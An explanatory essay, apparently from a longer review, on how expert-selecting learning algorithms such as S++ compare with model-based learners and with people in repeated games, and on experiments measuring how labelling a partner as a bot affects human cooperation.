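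In a preprint of their paper, Crandall and colleagues contrast machines' reliance on random exploration with the intuition, cultural norms and emotional signals that seem to help people cooperate. Crandall had already seen a similar problem in expert algorithms that often switched strategies to test them. Their behaviour was incoherent to their partners, which made compromise difficult. But those algorithms changed their behaviour far more often than the model-based learner does, so the finding may not apply to two stray moves in a game.

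One remedy is for the learner to explore less once it is doing well. M-Qubed stops making random moves if it has recently been in a state whose estimated value is close to the highest. Crandall and Goodrich found that removing this rule had little or no effect on M-Qubed's results, but its partners were algorithms and the games lasted 300,000 rounds, which left plenty of time to repair a misunderstanding. A person playing fifty rounds has less time and may hold a grudge. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not test a version of the learner without random moves, so their study cannot separate the effect of exploration from that of the learner's other weaknesses.

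### How well the learner represents reinforcement learning

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used the model-based learner to represent "traditional (older) AI algorithms". It belongs to a well-known family, but it performed differently from other members in Crandall and colleagues' comparison of 25 algorithms. The table gives the rank of several learners by average payoff against all the algorithms across the 144 games with two actions per player.

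| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Model-based learner, one-round memory | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Model-based learner, two-round memory | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| WoLF-PHC | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 |

In games of 100 rounds, the learner ranked well above Q-learning, which is probably the best-known reinforcement learning algorithm and learns the value of actions without modeling its partner. The learner was therefore a strong choice for a session with people. If it does worse than people, most of the other reinforcement learners in the table would probably have done even worse in the same time.

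Over 50,000 rounds the order changes, and M-Qubed and Q-learning both come out ahead. M-Qubed also had the highest average payoff in Crandall and Goodrich's tournament of 17 algorithms in twelve games. A poor result for the model-based learner in fifty rounds would be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve with more time.

The version of the learner that remembers one round suits short games. The version that remembers two helps only when the game is long enough to observe each state often, because the extra round raises the number of states in a two-action game from 4 to 16. If all states came up equally often, fifty rounds would give about three observations of each instead of twelve.

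Fictitious play came second, which counts against the decision to leave it out. Across many games and partners, a simple estimate that quickly becomes accurate seems to help more in the short run than planning ahead. Still, the decision makes sense for the games used with people. Fictitious play would have defected in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an experiment is hardly needed to find out how people respond to constant defection.

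The model-based learner starts every game with no knowledge of people. It therefore avoids assuming that its partner is like itself, an error described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. But it also has to learn what is generally true of people, such as their readiness to return a favour, from scratch with each partner.

Crandall and colleagues list the model-based learner among the strategies that S++ chooses from, so the contrast between the two is not simply one of old and new methods. If S++ does better, the gain must come from its other strategies and the way it selects among them.

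## Choosing a learner that selects among expert strategies

The designer of an expert algorithm supplies a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and the algorithm learns only which one to follow with its current partner. An expert can be as simple as constant defection or as elaborate as the model-based learner.

Choosing among experts makes the learning problem much smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who reacts only to the last round must choose an opening move and a reply to each of four outcomes, which gives 32 possible strategies. A player who reacts to the last two rounds has about two million. Crandall gave his first version of S++ twelve experts for this game. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (2014), he compares choosing among experts to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by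 playing them.

Unlike a slot machine, a partner can react to earlier play. A partner who meets a hostile expert in the first ten rounds may treat a friendly one differently in the next ten, so it is hard to say how well each expert would have done.

### Why minimising regret leads to defection

A common way to judge expert algorithms is by their regret. Regret is what the best single expert would have earned against the partner's actual moves, minus what the algorithm earned. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero or below as the game goes on.

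This calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so a player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma never has any regret. This is true even with tit for tat, where the player soon earns only 0.20 per round when 0.60 was available. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* gives the example of a patient partner who waits for the other player to start cooperating and eventually gives up. A regret-minimising algorithm learns to always defect with this partner too.

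Crandall proposed a different measure, which he called disappointment. It also compares the algorithm with its best expert, but it lets the partner respond to that expert:

disappointment = (average payoff from following the best expert since round 1) − (average payoff earned).

His example of twenty rounds against tit for tat shows how far the two measures can disagree.

| | Average payoff | Average regret | Average disappointment |
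|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Always defect** | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The constant cooperator has a regret of 0.40 because tit for tat cooperated in every round, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 1.00. Its disappointment is zero because tit for tat would not have made those moves if the player had defected.

With a given partner and set of experts, the best expert's payoff is fixed. A player who earns more therefore always has less disappointment, which is not true of regret. But an algorithm cannot compute its disappointment during a game, since it sees only how the partner responded to what it did. If the partner is a program, a researcher can compute it afterwards by running the game again with each expert. This does not work with people, because they remember the first game.

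### Why no algorithm can avoid disappointment

Some partners give a player only one chance. Suppose one partner follows Grim, and another defects forever unless the player defects in the first round, in which case it cooperates forever. Cooperating in the first round keeps Grim cooperating but makes the other partner defect forever, and defecting does the reverse. A player who doesn't know which partner it has can't be sure of choosing the right first move, and by the time it finds out, it can't undo a mistake.

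Crandall's proof uses a more extreme case. The partner cooperates for 100 rounds and then checks whether the player's moves matched a secret sequence. If they did, it cooperates forever; otherwise it defects forever. An expert that happens to play the sequence and then defects will average close to 1.00 in a long game. An algorithm that does not know the sequence has to guess among 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, and after a wrong guess it can earn no more than 0.20 per round. It can therefore guarantee only that its disappointment will not exceed 0.80. In general, when the highest payoff is 1, this limit is 1 minus the maximin value.

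De Farias and Megiddo avoid the problem by assuming that the partner is flexible, meaning that if the player follows one expert for long enough, the player's average payoff approaches a value that does not depend on what happened before. Tit for tat is flexible with a player who always cooperates, because an earlier defection affects only its next move, but Grim is not. Crandall points out that many learning algorithms are not flexible either, so he aimed more modestly to reach low disappointment quickly with many known kinds of partner.

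### Computing the target solutions

S++ begins before the first round by looking for compromises that the players might agree on, called target solutions. The method described here is the one that Crandall and colleagues used in their studies with people. The algorithm chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and finds the joint play with the highest value of

ω × (own payoff) + (1−ω) × (partner's payoff).

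It then repeats this with other weights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weighted sum is 0.60 for mutual cooperation and 0.20 for mutual defection, whatever the weight. The sum is ω if only the player defects and 1−ω if only the partner defects. Weights above 0.6 therefore select exploitation of the partner, weights below 0.4 select exploitation by the partner, and weights in between select mutual cooperation, so no weight selects mutual defection.

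S++ also considers alternating between two of these solutions, which gives six candidates in all.

| Solution | Player's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Player always exploits partner | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Partner always exploits player | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Player exploits partner every other round, otherwise mutual cooperation | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Partner exploits player every other round, otherwise mutual cooperation | 0.30 | 0.80 |
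| Players take turns exploiting each other | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Longer cycles are possible, but S++ leaves them out because a partner would find them hard to recognise.

S++ selects up to five of the candidates. One is the most equal solution, which here is mutual cooperation. Two others are each player's best solution among those that give the other player at least the maximin value. In this game, they are the two lopsided deals that give one player 0.80 and the other 0.30, since constant exploitation leaves one player with less than the maximin value of 0.20. S++ fills any remaining places with solutions whose payoffs differ most from those already selected. Selecting more solutions would give the players more deals to choose from, but S++ would take longer to learn which one works.

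Crandall's first version listed all suitable sequences of one or two outcomes, which is impractical when each round consists of many moves. In his later example, two households' tasks compete for a limited electricity supply, and a round can pass through 2,033 different situations. The weighted sums reduce even this game to a few compromises.

### Building the experts

Each target solution produces two experts. The trigger strategy plays its part of the solution and punishes a partner who departs from it. The follower plays the same part but never punishes. Followers are useful when the partner proposes the solution, because two players who insist on different solutions will only punish each other.

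A trigger strategy punishes a partner who deviates from the target by holding the partner's payoff as low as the strategy can force it. The punishment stops once the partner has earned less since deviating than it would have earned by keeping to the target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the target is mutual cooperation and the partner defects and keeps defecting during the punishment, the strategy also defects until the partner has lost more from mutual defection than it gained from its first defection.

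| Rounds since the deviation began | Partner's total | Total from keeping to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: partner defects | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2: first round of punishment | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3: second round of punishment | 1.40 | 1.80 |

A partner who keeps defecting has broken even after one round of punishment, so a second is needed to make the defection a loss. If the partner cooperates during the punishment, one round is enough, because it gets nothing in that round and its total is 1.00 instead of 1.20. One round is also enough in Chicken. A partner who drives on alone and then swerves during the punishment earns 1.00 + 0.33 = 1.33 over two rounds, but would have earned 1.68 by swerving in both.

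This is far more forgiving than Grim, but over the three rounds in the table, the player who punishes loses 1.40 compared with cooperation, while the partner loses 0.40. If the partner never stops defecting, the trigger strategy returns to cooperation every third round and averages only 0.13, less than the maximin value. It works only with a partner who responds to punishment, so S++ needs other experts and a way to switch to them.

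The version used with people had thirteen experts: five trigger strategies, five followers, the maximin strategy, the model-based learner and a preventative strategy. Crandall designed the preventative strategy, Bouncer, for partners that do not recognise punishment. It chooses actions that keep the two players' payoffs as close as possible, even when this lowers its own payoff, so that the partner gains little by trying to get ahead.

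### Keeping the experts that could pay enough

S++ selects only from experts whose potential is at least its aspiration level, α. An expert's potential is the highest average payoff that S++ could reasonably achieve by using it. The aspiration level is S++'s current estimate of the average payoff it will reach.

In Crandall's first version, the potentials depend on the type of expert:

- **Trigger strategies:** the average payoff if the partner plays its best response.
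- **Followers:** the value of the target solution if the partner's recent moves are consistent with it, and zero otherwise.
- **The maximin strategy:** the maximin value.
- **The model-based learner:** the average payoff of the best reply to the partner's estimated behaviour.

The aspiration level, α, starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ tries the most profitable deals first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trigger strategy with a target of 0.80 qualifies when α is 0.70. One that offers mutual cooperation qualifies only once α has fallen to 0.60, and one that offers to take turns only once it has fallen to 0.50. If no expert qualifies, S++ uses the model-based learner.

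Two copies of S++ start by trying to bully each other in Chicken because each first tries the deals that favour itself, then turns to fairer ones when those fail. Crandall and colleagues found that S++ gives in to a partner that always bullies, and learns to bully a model-based learner that remembers two rounds.

### Choosing by the satisficing rule

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The satisficing learner from *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008), one of the slow algorithms in the 2014 speed test, applies this idea to single actions. It picks an action at random whenever the last payoff fell short of its aspiration level.

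The rule can lead to cooperation even if neither player knows anything about the other's payoffs. When two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with aspiration levels between 0.20 and 0.60, mutual defection satisfies neither of them, and exploitation leaves the exploited player dissatisfied. They keep changing their actions until they reach mutual cooperation, which satisfies both, and then stay there. If the aspiration levels remain in this range, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes eight rounds on average. With aspiration levels below 0.20, mutual defection would satisfy both players and they would never leave it, so high initial aspirations are important.

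S++ applies a slower form of the rule to experts. It follows an expert for m rounds and records the average payoff R. It keeps the expert if R is at least α. If R is lower, it keeps the expert with probability (R/α)<sup>m</sup> and otherwise picks at random from the experts that qualify. In Crandall's first version, the m rounds end as soon as an outcome repeats, so S++ reviews its choice every few rounds until play settles and every round after that.

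Before each new choice, S++ also updates its aspiration level:

new α = λ<sup>m</sup>α + (1−λ<sup>m</sup>)R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. For example, suppose that α is 0.6, λ is 0.9, and an expert has averaged 0.2 over two rounds. Since 0.9² is 0.81,

new α = 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.486 + 0.038 = 0.524.

The probability of keeping the expert is then (0.2/0.524)², or about 15 per cent. If the expert had averaged 0.5, the new α would have been 0.581 and the probability about 74 per cent. S++ usually keeps an expert that falls slightly short and quickly drops one that falls far short.

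Crandall used a λ of 0.99, which makes the aspiration level fall much more slowly than a λ of 0.9. For a player who earns 0.20 per round, α would take 29 rounds to fall from 0.60 to 0.50, rather than three. A slow decline keeps S++ from settling for a poor deal too soon, but in a fifty-round game it may leave little time to benefit from a modest one.

The original algorithm has two further rules that can override the aspiration level. The first makes S++ follow the model-based learner if that learner has earned at least as much as any other expert still under consideration. This corrects a weakness of satisficing, since a learner whose aspirations have fallen may settle for less than it could get. The second switches S++ to the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls more than 100 points below what it would have earned by receiving the maximin value every round. This guarantees safety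 in a very long game, but it cannot take effect in fifty rounds because no player can gain or lose that many points in that time.

### How EEE and Exp3 choose

EEE (exploration-exploitation experts) usually follows the expert with the best average payoff so far and sometimes picks one at random. In De Farias and Megiddo's *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, it follows each chosen expert for several rounds to observe how the partner responds. It rates an expert only by the payoffs received while following that expert. EEE can therefore learn, unlike a regret minimiser, that cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner raises its payoff.

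De Farias and Megiddo proved that, with suitable settings, EEE eventually does at least as well as its best expert did while EEE was using it. That can be a low standard, because an expert's record depends on how the learner treated its partner earlier. In Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma tests, several algorithms almost met this standard after 50,000 rounds with the same partner, yet their average payoffs were very different.

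Testing experts one after another also takes time. Crandall had EEE follow each choice for four rounds in two-action games, so a fifty-round game allows about twelve choices, barely enough to try each of the twelve experts in the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

Exp3 chooses among experts as it does among single actions, by weight and with a small share of purely random choices. After each round, it divides the payoff by the probability with which it chose the expert, and raises that expert's weight exponentially with the result (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*). The division makes up for some experts having fewer chances to earn a payoff.

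Auer and colleagues proved that with K options and T rounds, the expected total regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K) if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With twelve experts and fifty rounds, this limit is about 102 points, which is uninformative because nobody can earn more than 50. Over 50,000 rounds it is only 0.06 per round, a meaningful guarantee. But the proof assumes the payoffs are fixed in advance, so, like other results about regret, it does not account for a partner who reacts to the learner's choices.

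Crandall tested whether his way of narrowing the choice would help these algorithms too. He applied it to EEE, Exp3, UCB1, and S, the satisficing algorithm on which S++ is based. Each played ten games with twelve kinds of partner. After 1,000 rounds, all four modified versions had an average disappointment below 0.05, a substantial improvement on the originals. Turning off the two overriding rules usually made little difference, so most of the gain came from discarding experts with low potential.

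Crandall argues that the narrower choice helps because it reduces early switching between experts, which confuses partners. In an earlier test with 17 partners, reported in *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts* (Crandall, 2013), S++ was the best of the improved algorithms and learned effective strategies within tens of rounds.

Starting with a high aspiration level can also waste time. Against a partner that insists on the deal that favours it most, the original EEE did better than the improved version over the first 100 rounds. In some games, the experts with high potential earned little, and the improved version could not use the right expert until its aspiration level fell.

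### The tournament of 25 algorithms

S++ was also among the 25 algorithms that Crandall and colleagues compared across the 144 two-action games. Average payoff was one of six measures they used for the ranking:

- **Average payoff** across all games and partners.
- **Best score**, the percentage of partners with which the algorithm earned more than any other did.
- **Worst-case score**, its lowest relative score.
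- **Simulated evolution**, its share of a population over 10,000 generations in which successful algorithms spread.
- **Two elimination tournaments**, which drop algorithms in stages.

The table gives each algorithm's rank in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, in that order.

| Measure | S++ | Model-based, one-round memory | Model-based, two-round memory | EEE | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
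| Average payoff | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 10 | 14, 5, 5 | 11, 8, 7 | 19, 23, 11 |
| Best score | 2, 1, 2 | 5, 4, 7 | 13, 8, 6 | 14, 9, 5 | 16, 23, 15 |
| Worst-case score | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 7, 14 | 19, 5, 3 | 9, 4, 2 | 16, 23, 6 |
| Simulated evolution | 1, 1, 1 | 11, 11, 13 | 18, 9, 4 | 14, 10, 9 | 15, 23, 12 |
| Elimination tournament 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 9, 7, 10 | 18, 6, 5 | 13, 9, 8 | 15, 25, 13 |
| Elimination tournament 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 7, 10 | 18, 6, 4 | 13, 10, 8 | 17, 25, 12 |
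| **Mean rank** | **1.2** | **8.5** | **9.2** | **9.1** | **17.2** |

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. The 100-round results matter most for sessions with people. In those results, S++ was well ahead of EEE, which needed longer games to do well.

Crandall and colleagues credit S++'s performance to both the variety of its experts and the way it selects among them. They also entered versions of the expert algorithms with a simpler set of experts, which lets us compare the two explanations. The next table shows mean ranks over all 18 rankings.

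| Selection method | Full set of experts | Simpler experts |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Better experts helped all three algorithms, but S++ with simpler experts still ranked above EEE with the full set. The selection method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the experts. S, which does not discard experts with low potential, had a mean rank of 6.4, so discarding them again appears to account for much of S++'s advantage.

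Part of the explanation is that S++ seldom departed from mutual cooperation once it was established, which Crandall and colleagues call loyalty. The satisficing rule makes this more likely because it doesn't prompt S++ to test other experts while the current one meets its aspiration level. EEE keeps making occasional random choices even when cooperation is going well.

The ranking is strong evidence that S++ adapts well to other algorithms, but weaker evidence of how well it adapts to people. Bully, a fixed strategy that insists on the enforceable deal that is best for itself, ranked third by average payoff after 100 rounds and tied for first after 50,000. It benefits from the many algorithms that learn to give in, and people may be less willing to do so. Ranks also don't show how large the differences in payoff were. All the algorithms date from 2018 or earlier, so the tournament does not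 show how S++ compares with newer players such as GPT-5.2, the language model that Anwar and Georgalos paired with people in 2026.

### What S++ knows before play begins

S++ starts with the rules and both players' payoffs, but not its partner's strategy. It needs the partner's payoffs to compute the compromises and the length of punishments. The model-based learner needs only its own payoffs, so this extra information may explain part of S++'s advantage over it.

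The participants in the 2014 study had the same information as S++. But S++ has already computed a set of compromises when the first round begins, while a person has to find them by studying the table. This difference probably matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more in a game like Chaos.

In many real situations, a player can only estimate what the other wants. In his tournaments of random three-action games, Crandall simulated this by adding random errors to each algorithm's information about its partner's payoffs. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 in one tournament and 0.30 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Algorithms that relied on a single precomputed deal earned much less, while S++ was only slightly affected. Crandall's explanation is that S++ has many deals to fall back on and keeps comparing them throughout the game.

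## Running the sessions with human participants

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 58 participants from a university campus, almost all graduate students or postdocs. Each participant played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's game and Chaos, with a different partner in each: another participant, the model-based learner, S++, or a program similar to tit for tat. The participants did not know which partner they had in each game.

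The participants sat at desktop computers, usually in groups of about six. The screen showed the payoff table, and after each round it also showed the partner's action and both players' payoffs. A game lasted between 50 and 57 rounds, but the participants did not know the length in advance. Each person earned between $5 and $15, in proportion to the points they scored.

The program similar to tit for tat was originally a control. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later decided to report only on learning algorithms, so about a quarter of the games that people played do not appear in the results. They mention only that this program did very well in some situations, very badly in others, and worse than S++ overall.

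### Hiding the length of the game

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues kept each game's length secret and varied it slightly so that players wouldn't defect as the end approached. They analysed only the first 50 rounds of each game, which gave all games the same weight.

This protection weakens as the session goes on, because someone who has counted the rounds in three games can guess fairly well when the fourth will end. Another drawback is that researchers don't know how long participants expected a game to last. A person who thinks it will end after 20 rounds has less reason to build up cooperation than one who expects 100.

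The usual alternative is to tell participants the probability that the game will continue after each round. Anwar and Georgalos set this at 80 per cent and told their participants so, which lets researchers calculate whether a threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. But such games last five rounds on average, and fewer than one in 50,000 would reach round 50, so a learning algorithm would have little time to learn. A probability of 98 per cent gives an average of 50 rounds, but about 18 per cent of games then end within ten rounds and 13 per cent go on for more than 100. Researchers can limit this unevenness by drawing the lengths in advance and using the same ones in every session, as Anwar and Georgalos did.

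Telling players only the maximum number of rounds also works. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, told people that a group game would last at most 40 rounds and stopped it after 20. Every group then plays the same number of rounds without knowing when the game will end, but the stated maximum would be less convincing to people who had played before.

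### Paying by score

Participants who earn a flat fee can be generous without losing money, or click at random to finish sooner. Paying them by score gives them a reason to try and the same goal as the algorithm, which is to collect as many points as possible. It matters that they earn money for their own points and not for beating their partner, because a prize for the higher score would turn every game into a zero-sum contest.

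The drawback is that the stakes in each round are small. With at least 200 rounds to play and a top payment of $15, a successful defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma was worth only a few cents. A participant could punish a partner out of spite, or keep cooperating out of kindness, and lose little money. People may also relax once they feel they have earned enough.

Anwar and Georgalos raised the stakes by paying for only one of the seven games each person played, chosen at random at the end. In that game, a round of mutual cooperation was worth £2.40, and defecting on a cooperator earned another 56 pence. Since any game might be the one paid, people have a reason to take them all seriously. However, the payment depends partly on luck, and because each game had only a one in seven chance of being paid, the expected gain from defecting was about 8 pence.

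### Varying the order

Having each person play four games instead of one yields four times as much data. But practice and fatigue could then distort the comparison between partners, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied the order of both the games and the partners. There are 24 possible orders of each, or 576 combinations, so 58 people could cover at most about a tenth of them.

Varying the order spreads the effects of earlier games across partners but does not remove them. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) measured such effects in two experiments with 4,171 people in all. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program and then ten with a real person. Those whose first partner had played tit for tat cooperated more with the second partner than those whose first partner had moved at random.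 In the second experiment, this difference disappeared about halfway through the second game. A first partner that always defected reduced cooperation with the second partner, an effect that took a few rounds to appear and then lasted.

In the 2014 study, how two people treated each other may have depended on which programs they had met before. The human baseline would then partly reflect the behaviour of the algorithms it was used to evaluate. Changing the game between partners may have weakened this effect, since what a player learns in Chicken doesn't transfer directly to Shapley's game. Giving each participant only one partner avoids the problem but requires far more people.

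### Concealing who plays with whom

A person who comes to a laboratory alone can easily guess that the partner is a program. The main advantage of a group session is that the partner could be any of the five other people at computers in the room. Group sessions are harder to schedule, and two people who play each other must both be ready at the same time. A program must also take roughly as long as a person to choose, or its speed will reveal that it is a program. Some participants from the same campus may know each other, and they may play more generously if the partner could be a colleague.

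Online experiments make it easier to recruit many strangers, but participants leave more readily. Of the 310 people who started a group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 246 finished it. One person's departure ended the game for the whole group. Makovi and colleagues let a program replace anyone who left, so that the others could finish and collect their pay, and excluded those groups from the analysis.

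Even careful concealment doesn't control what participants believe. When Mutzner and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had ever doubted the description of their group, 44 of 236 said yes. In Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, people who had just played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was a real person, although that partner was one. They found no such general difference in their second experiment, where they no longer paired people who had been through identical first games.

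### Measuring people in the same sessions

Taking the human baseline from earlier experiments with similar games would have saved the researchers money but made the comparison much weaker. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people's results in repeated games depend heavily on circumstances such as how the experimenter presents the game, how much time players have, and whether random errors affect their moves. If people play each other in the same sessions, on the same screens and for the same pay, these circumstances are the same for people and algorithms.

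Games between two people also require the most participants, because each game uses two. If each of the 58 participants met another person once, there were 29 such games, or about seven per payoff table. By the same calculation, S++ played 58 games with people, or about 14 or 15 per table. The human baseline that the algorithms had to match therefore came from half as many games as the results for S++.

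In 2026, Anwar and Georgalos ran out of available participants at Lancaster and had to run the sessions between people in Birmingham. They used the same software and instructions, and the two universities have similar students, but any difference between the results with human and machine partners could still be partly due to location.

A human baseline describes only the people who took part. Graduate students and postdocs are used to studying tables of numbers and may be better than most people at finding a good compromise in a game like Chaos. In that respect they are a demanding standard for the algorithms, but not necessarily a typical one.

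### An experiment with true and false labels

The participants in 2014 did not know whether they were playing with a person or a program. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of telling people which it was, both truthfully and falsely.

The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, either another participant or S++. Before the game, the researchers told each person either that the partner was a human or that it was a bot. About half of these labels were false.

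| | Label: human | Label: bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a person** | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| **Partner is S++** | 160 participants | 188 participants |

After the game, the researchers asked everyone to recall the label. Ten people got it wrong, and the researchers excluded their data and their partners' data.

According to the published summary of the methods, the first two people to sign up played each other, the third played a bot, and the pattern then repeated. This rule would pair twice as many participants with people as with bots, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so some further step must have balanced them.

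People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with other people, averaged over both labels. Much of this difference developed over the 50 rounds, as cooperation between people declined while S++ kept its partners' cooperation roughly constant.

The bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled this advantage. In the first round, the label made no statistically significant difference. In the second round, the human label raised cooperation about half as much as a cooperative first move by the partner did. The gap between the labels then persisted for the rest of the game, despite fifty rounds of experience with a fairly cooperative partner.

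S++ may have amplified the effect. Its aspiration level started at the payoff for mutual cooperation and fell as people defected, and it fell further when they knew they were playing with a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to keep trying for mutual cooperation. A person's initial distrust can therefore make the bot less cooperative, which then seems to justify the distrust.

As a simple remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 further participants that their partner was a bot and that people seem to do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who knew about the bot but received no advice. The advice was plausible, since people who cooperated more with S++ tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But this correlation doesn't prove that cooperating raised their earnings, because a game that goes well produces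 both more cooperation and more points.

### What hidden and disclosed partners can tell us

The four groups in the 2019 experiment make it possible to separate an algorithm's moves from its reputation:

- **Same label, different partners:** This comparison measures whether S++'s moves win more cooperation than people's moves do. They did.
- **Same partner, different labels:** This measures how much people's beliefs about the partner matter. The bot label cost about ten percentage points.
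- **True labels only:** This measures whether a machine that identifies itself does as well as a person. S++ did worse for most of the game and caught up only late, because cooperation between people had declined.

The 2014 study resembles the same-label comparison, because participants had the same information about all their partners. This design is good for measuring how well an algorithm plays, but researchers can't use it to predict how the algorithm would do with people who know what it is. The results for S++ show that the two can differ. If a program does badly when people know it is a program, the cause may be the label rather than its moves.

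Participants who aren't told whether their partner is a person or a program may suspect a program and play more cautiously than participants who are falsely told that a program is human. In the 2014 human baseline, people played each other without being sure that their partner was a person, so they may have cooperated less than people who knew.

### Later tests of the bot label

Several recent experiments have also found that people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. Makovi and colleagues had 1,988 people play in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and the four players shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.40 of a token for each one contributed, although the group gained.

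All the groups consisted entirely of people, but some participants believed that their three partners were machines. These participants contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round in the basic version of the game. The gap remained when players could either reward or punish each other, and disappeared only when they could do both.

When everyone in a group believes that the others are machines, each person may contribute less partly because the others do. Harrell and Traeger reduced this problem by using simple programmed partners that followed the same strategies whether they were labelled as humans or bots. In both experiments, people cooperated less with a partner labelled a bot, and they were especially willing to exploit a bot that always cooperated. But they became more cooperative towards a bot that always defected than towards a supposed human who did the same. Harrell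 and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to get the bot to cooperate, or that they tolerated behaviour from a bot that they would not accept from a person.

Mutzner and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable difference between groups told that a program was human and groups told that it was an AI. In their experiment, three people and the program played a similar group game for ten rounds, with 100 tokens each per round. A statistical test indicated that any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens.

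Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label did not matter because players saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had contributed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Makovi and colleagues found a clear gap even when players saw only the total. The number of machines may matter more. When Makovi and colleagues told people that only one or two of their three partners were machines, contributions were no lower than when people believed all three were human. A player in a two-player game has only one partner, so a game against an algorithm is closer to the case in which every partner is a machine.

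The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used two games in which players choose between self-interest and mutual benefit. Participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. The ten-point drop in the 2019 experiment may therefore not apply outside North America, where all its participants lived.

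A broader review suggests that the effect of having an artificial partner also depends on the kind of decision. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were less generous towards artificial partners and had fewer moral concerns about them, but their trust and their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can come from either kindness or strategy. Telling participants that their partner is artificial may therefore have more effect on those who cooperate out of concern for the partner than on those who cooperate to increase their own payoff.

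Participants' concern for their partner may also depend on who gets the partner's winnings. A program has no use for money, so a person who exploits it may feel that nobody loses. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having an artificial agent play on behalf of a human.

Findings with language models are mixed. *When Trust Collides* (2025) found that the partner's declared identity affected cooperation, while *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that the penalty depended on how the model behaved. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could chat with GPT-5.2, but they always labelled the partner truthfully. The model began by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games, which may have offset any distrust of machines.

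### The objection to deception

The 2014 study withheld information, but the 2019 study gave false information to 340 people. Economists generally reject such deception, while psychologists and sociologists often accept it if the researchers tell participants the truth afterwards. Ethics boards at the Masdar Institute and MIT oversaw the 2019 experiment.

Makovi and colleagues defend false labels as the only way to answer their question. If people cooperate less with a real machine, the cause may be its behaviour or their attitude to machines. To isolate the attitude, a researcher needs partners who behave like people but whom participants believe are machines. Makovi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may feel embarrassed when they learn the truth. They also warn that frequent deception may lead online participants to assume that supposedly human partners are machines, which would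 make the label's effect look smaller than it is. Harrell and Traeger are less worried, and cite earlier research in which deceiving participants in one study did not affect the validity of other studies.

The wider question of whether machines should be allowed to pass as human in everyday life became topical in 2018, when Google presented Duplex, a voice assistant that made phone bookings in a convincingly human voice. Critics called it deceitful and demanded that such machines identify themselves at the start of a conversation. The 2019 results suggest that disclosure may lead both sides to cooperate less.

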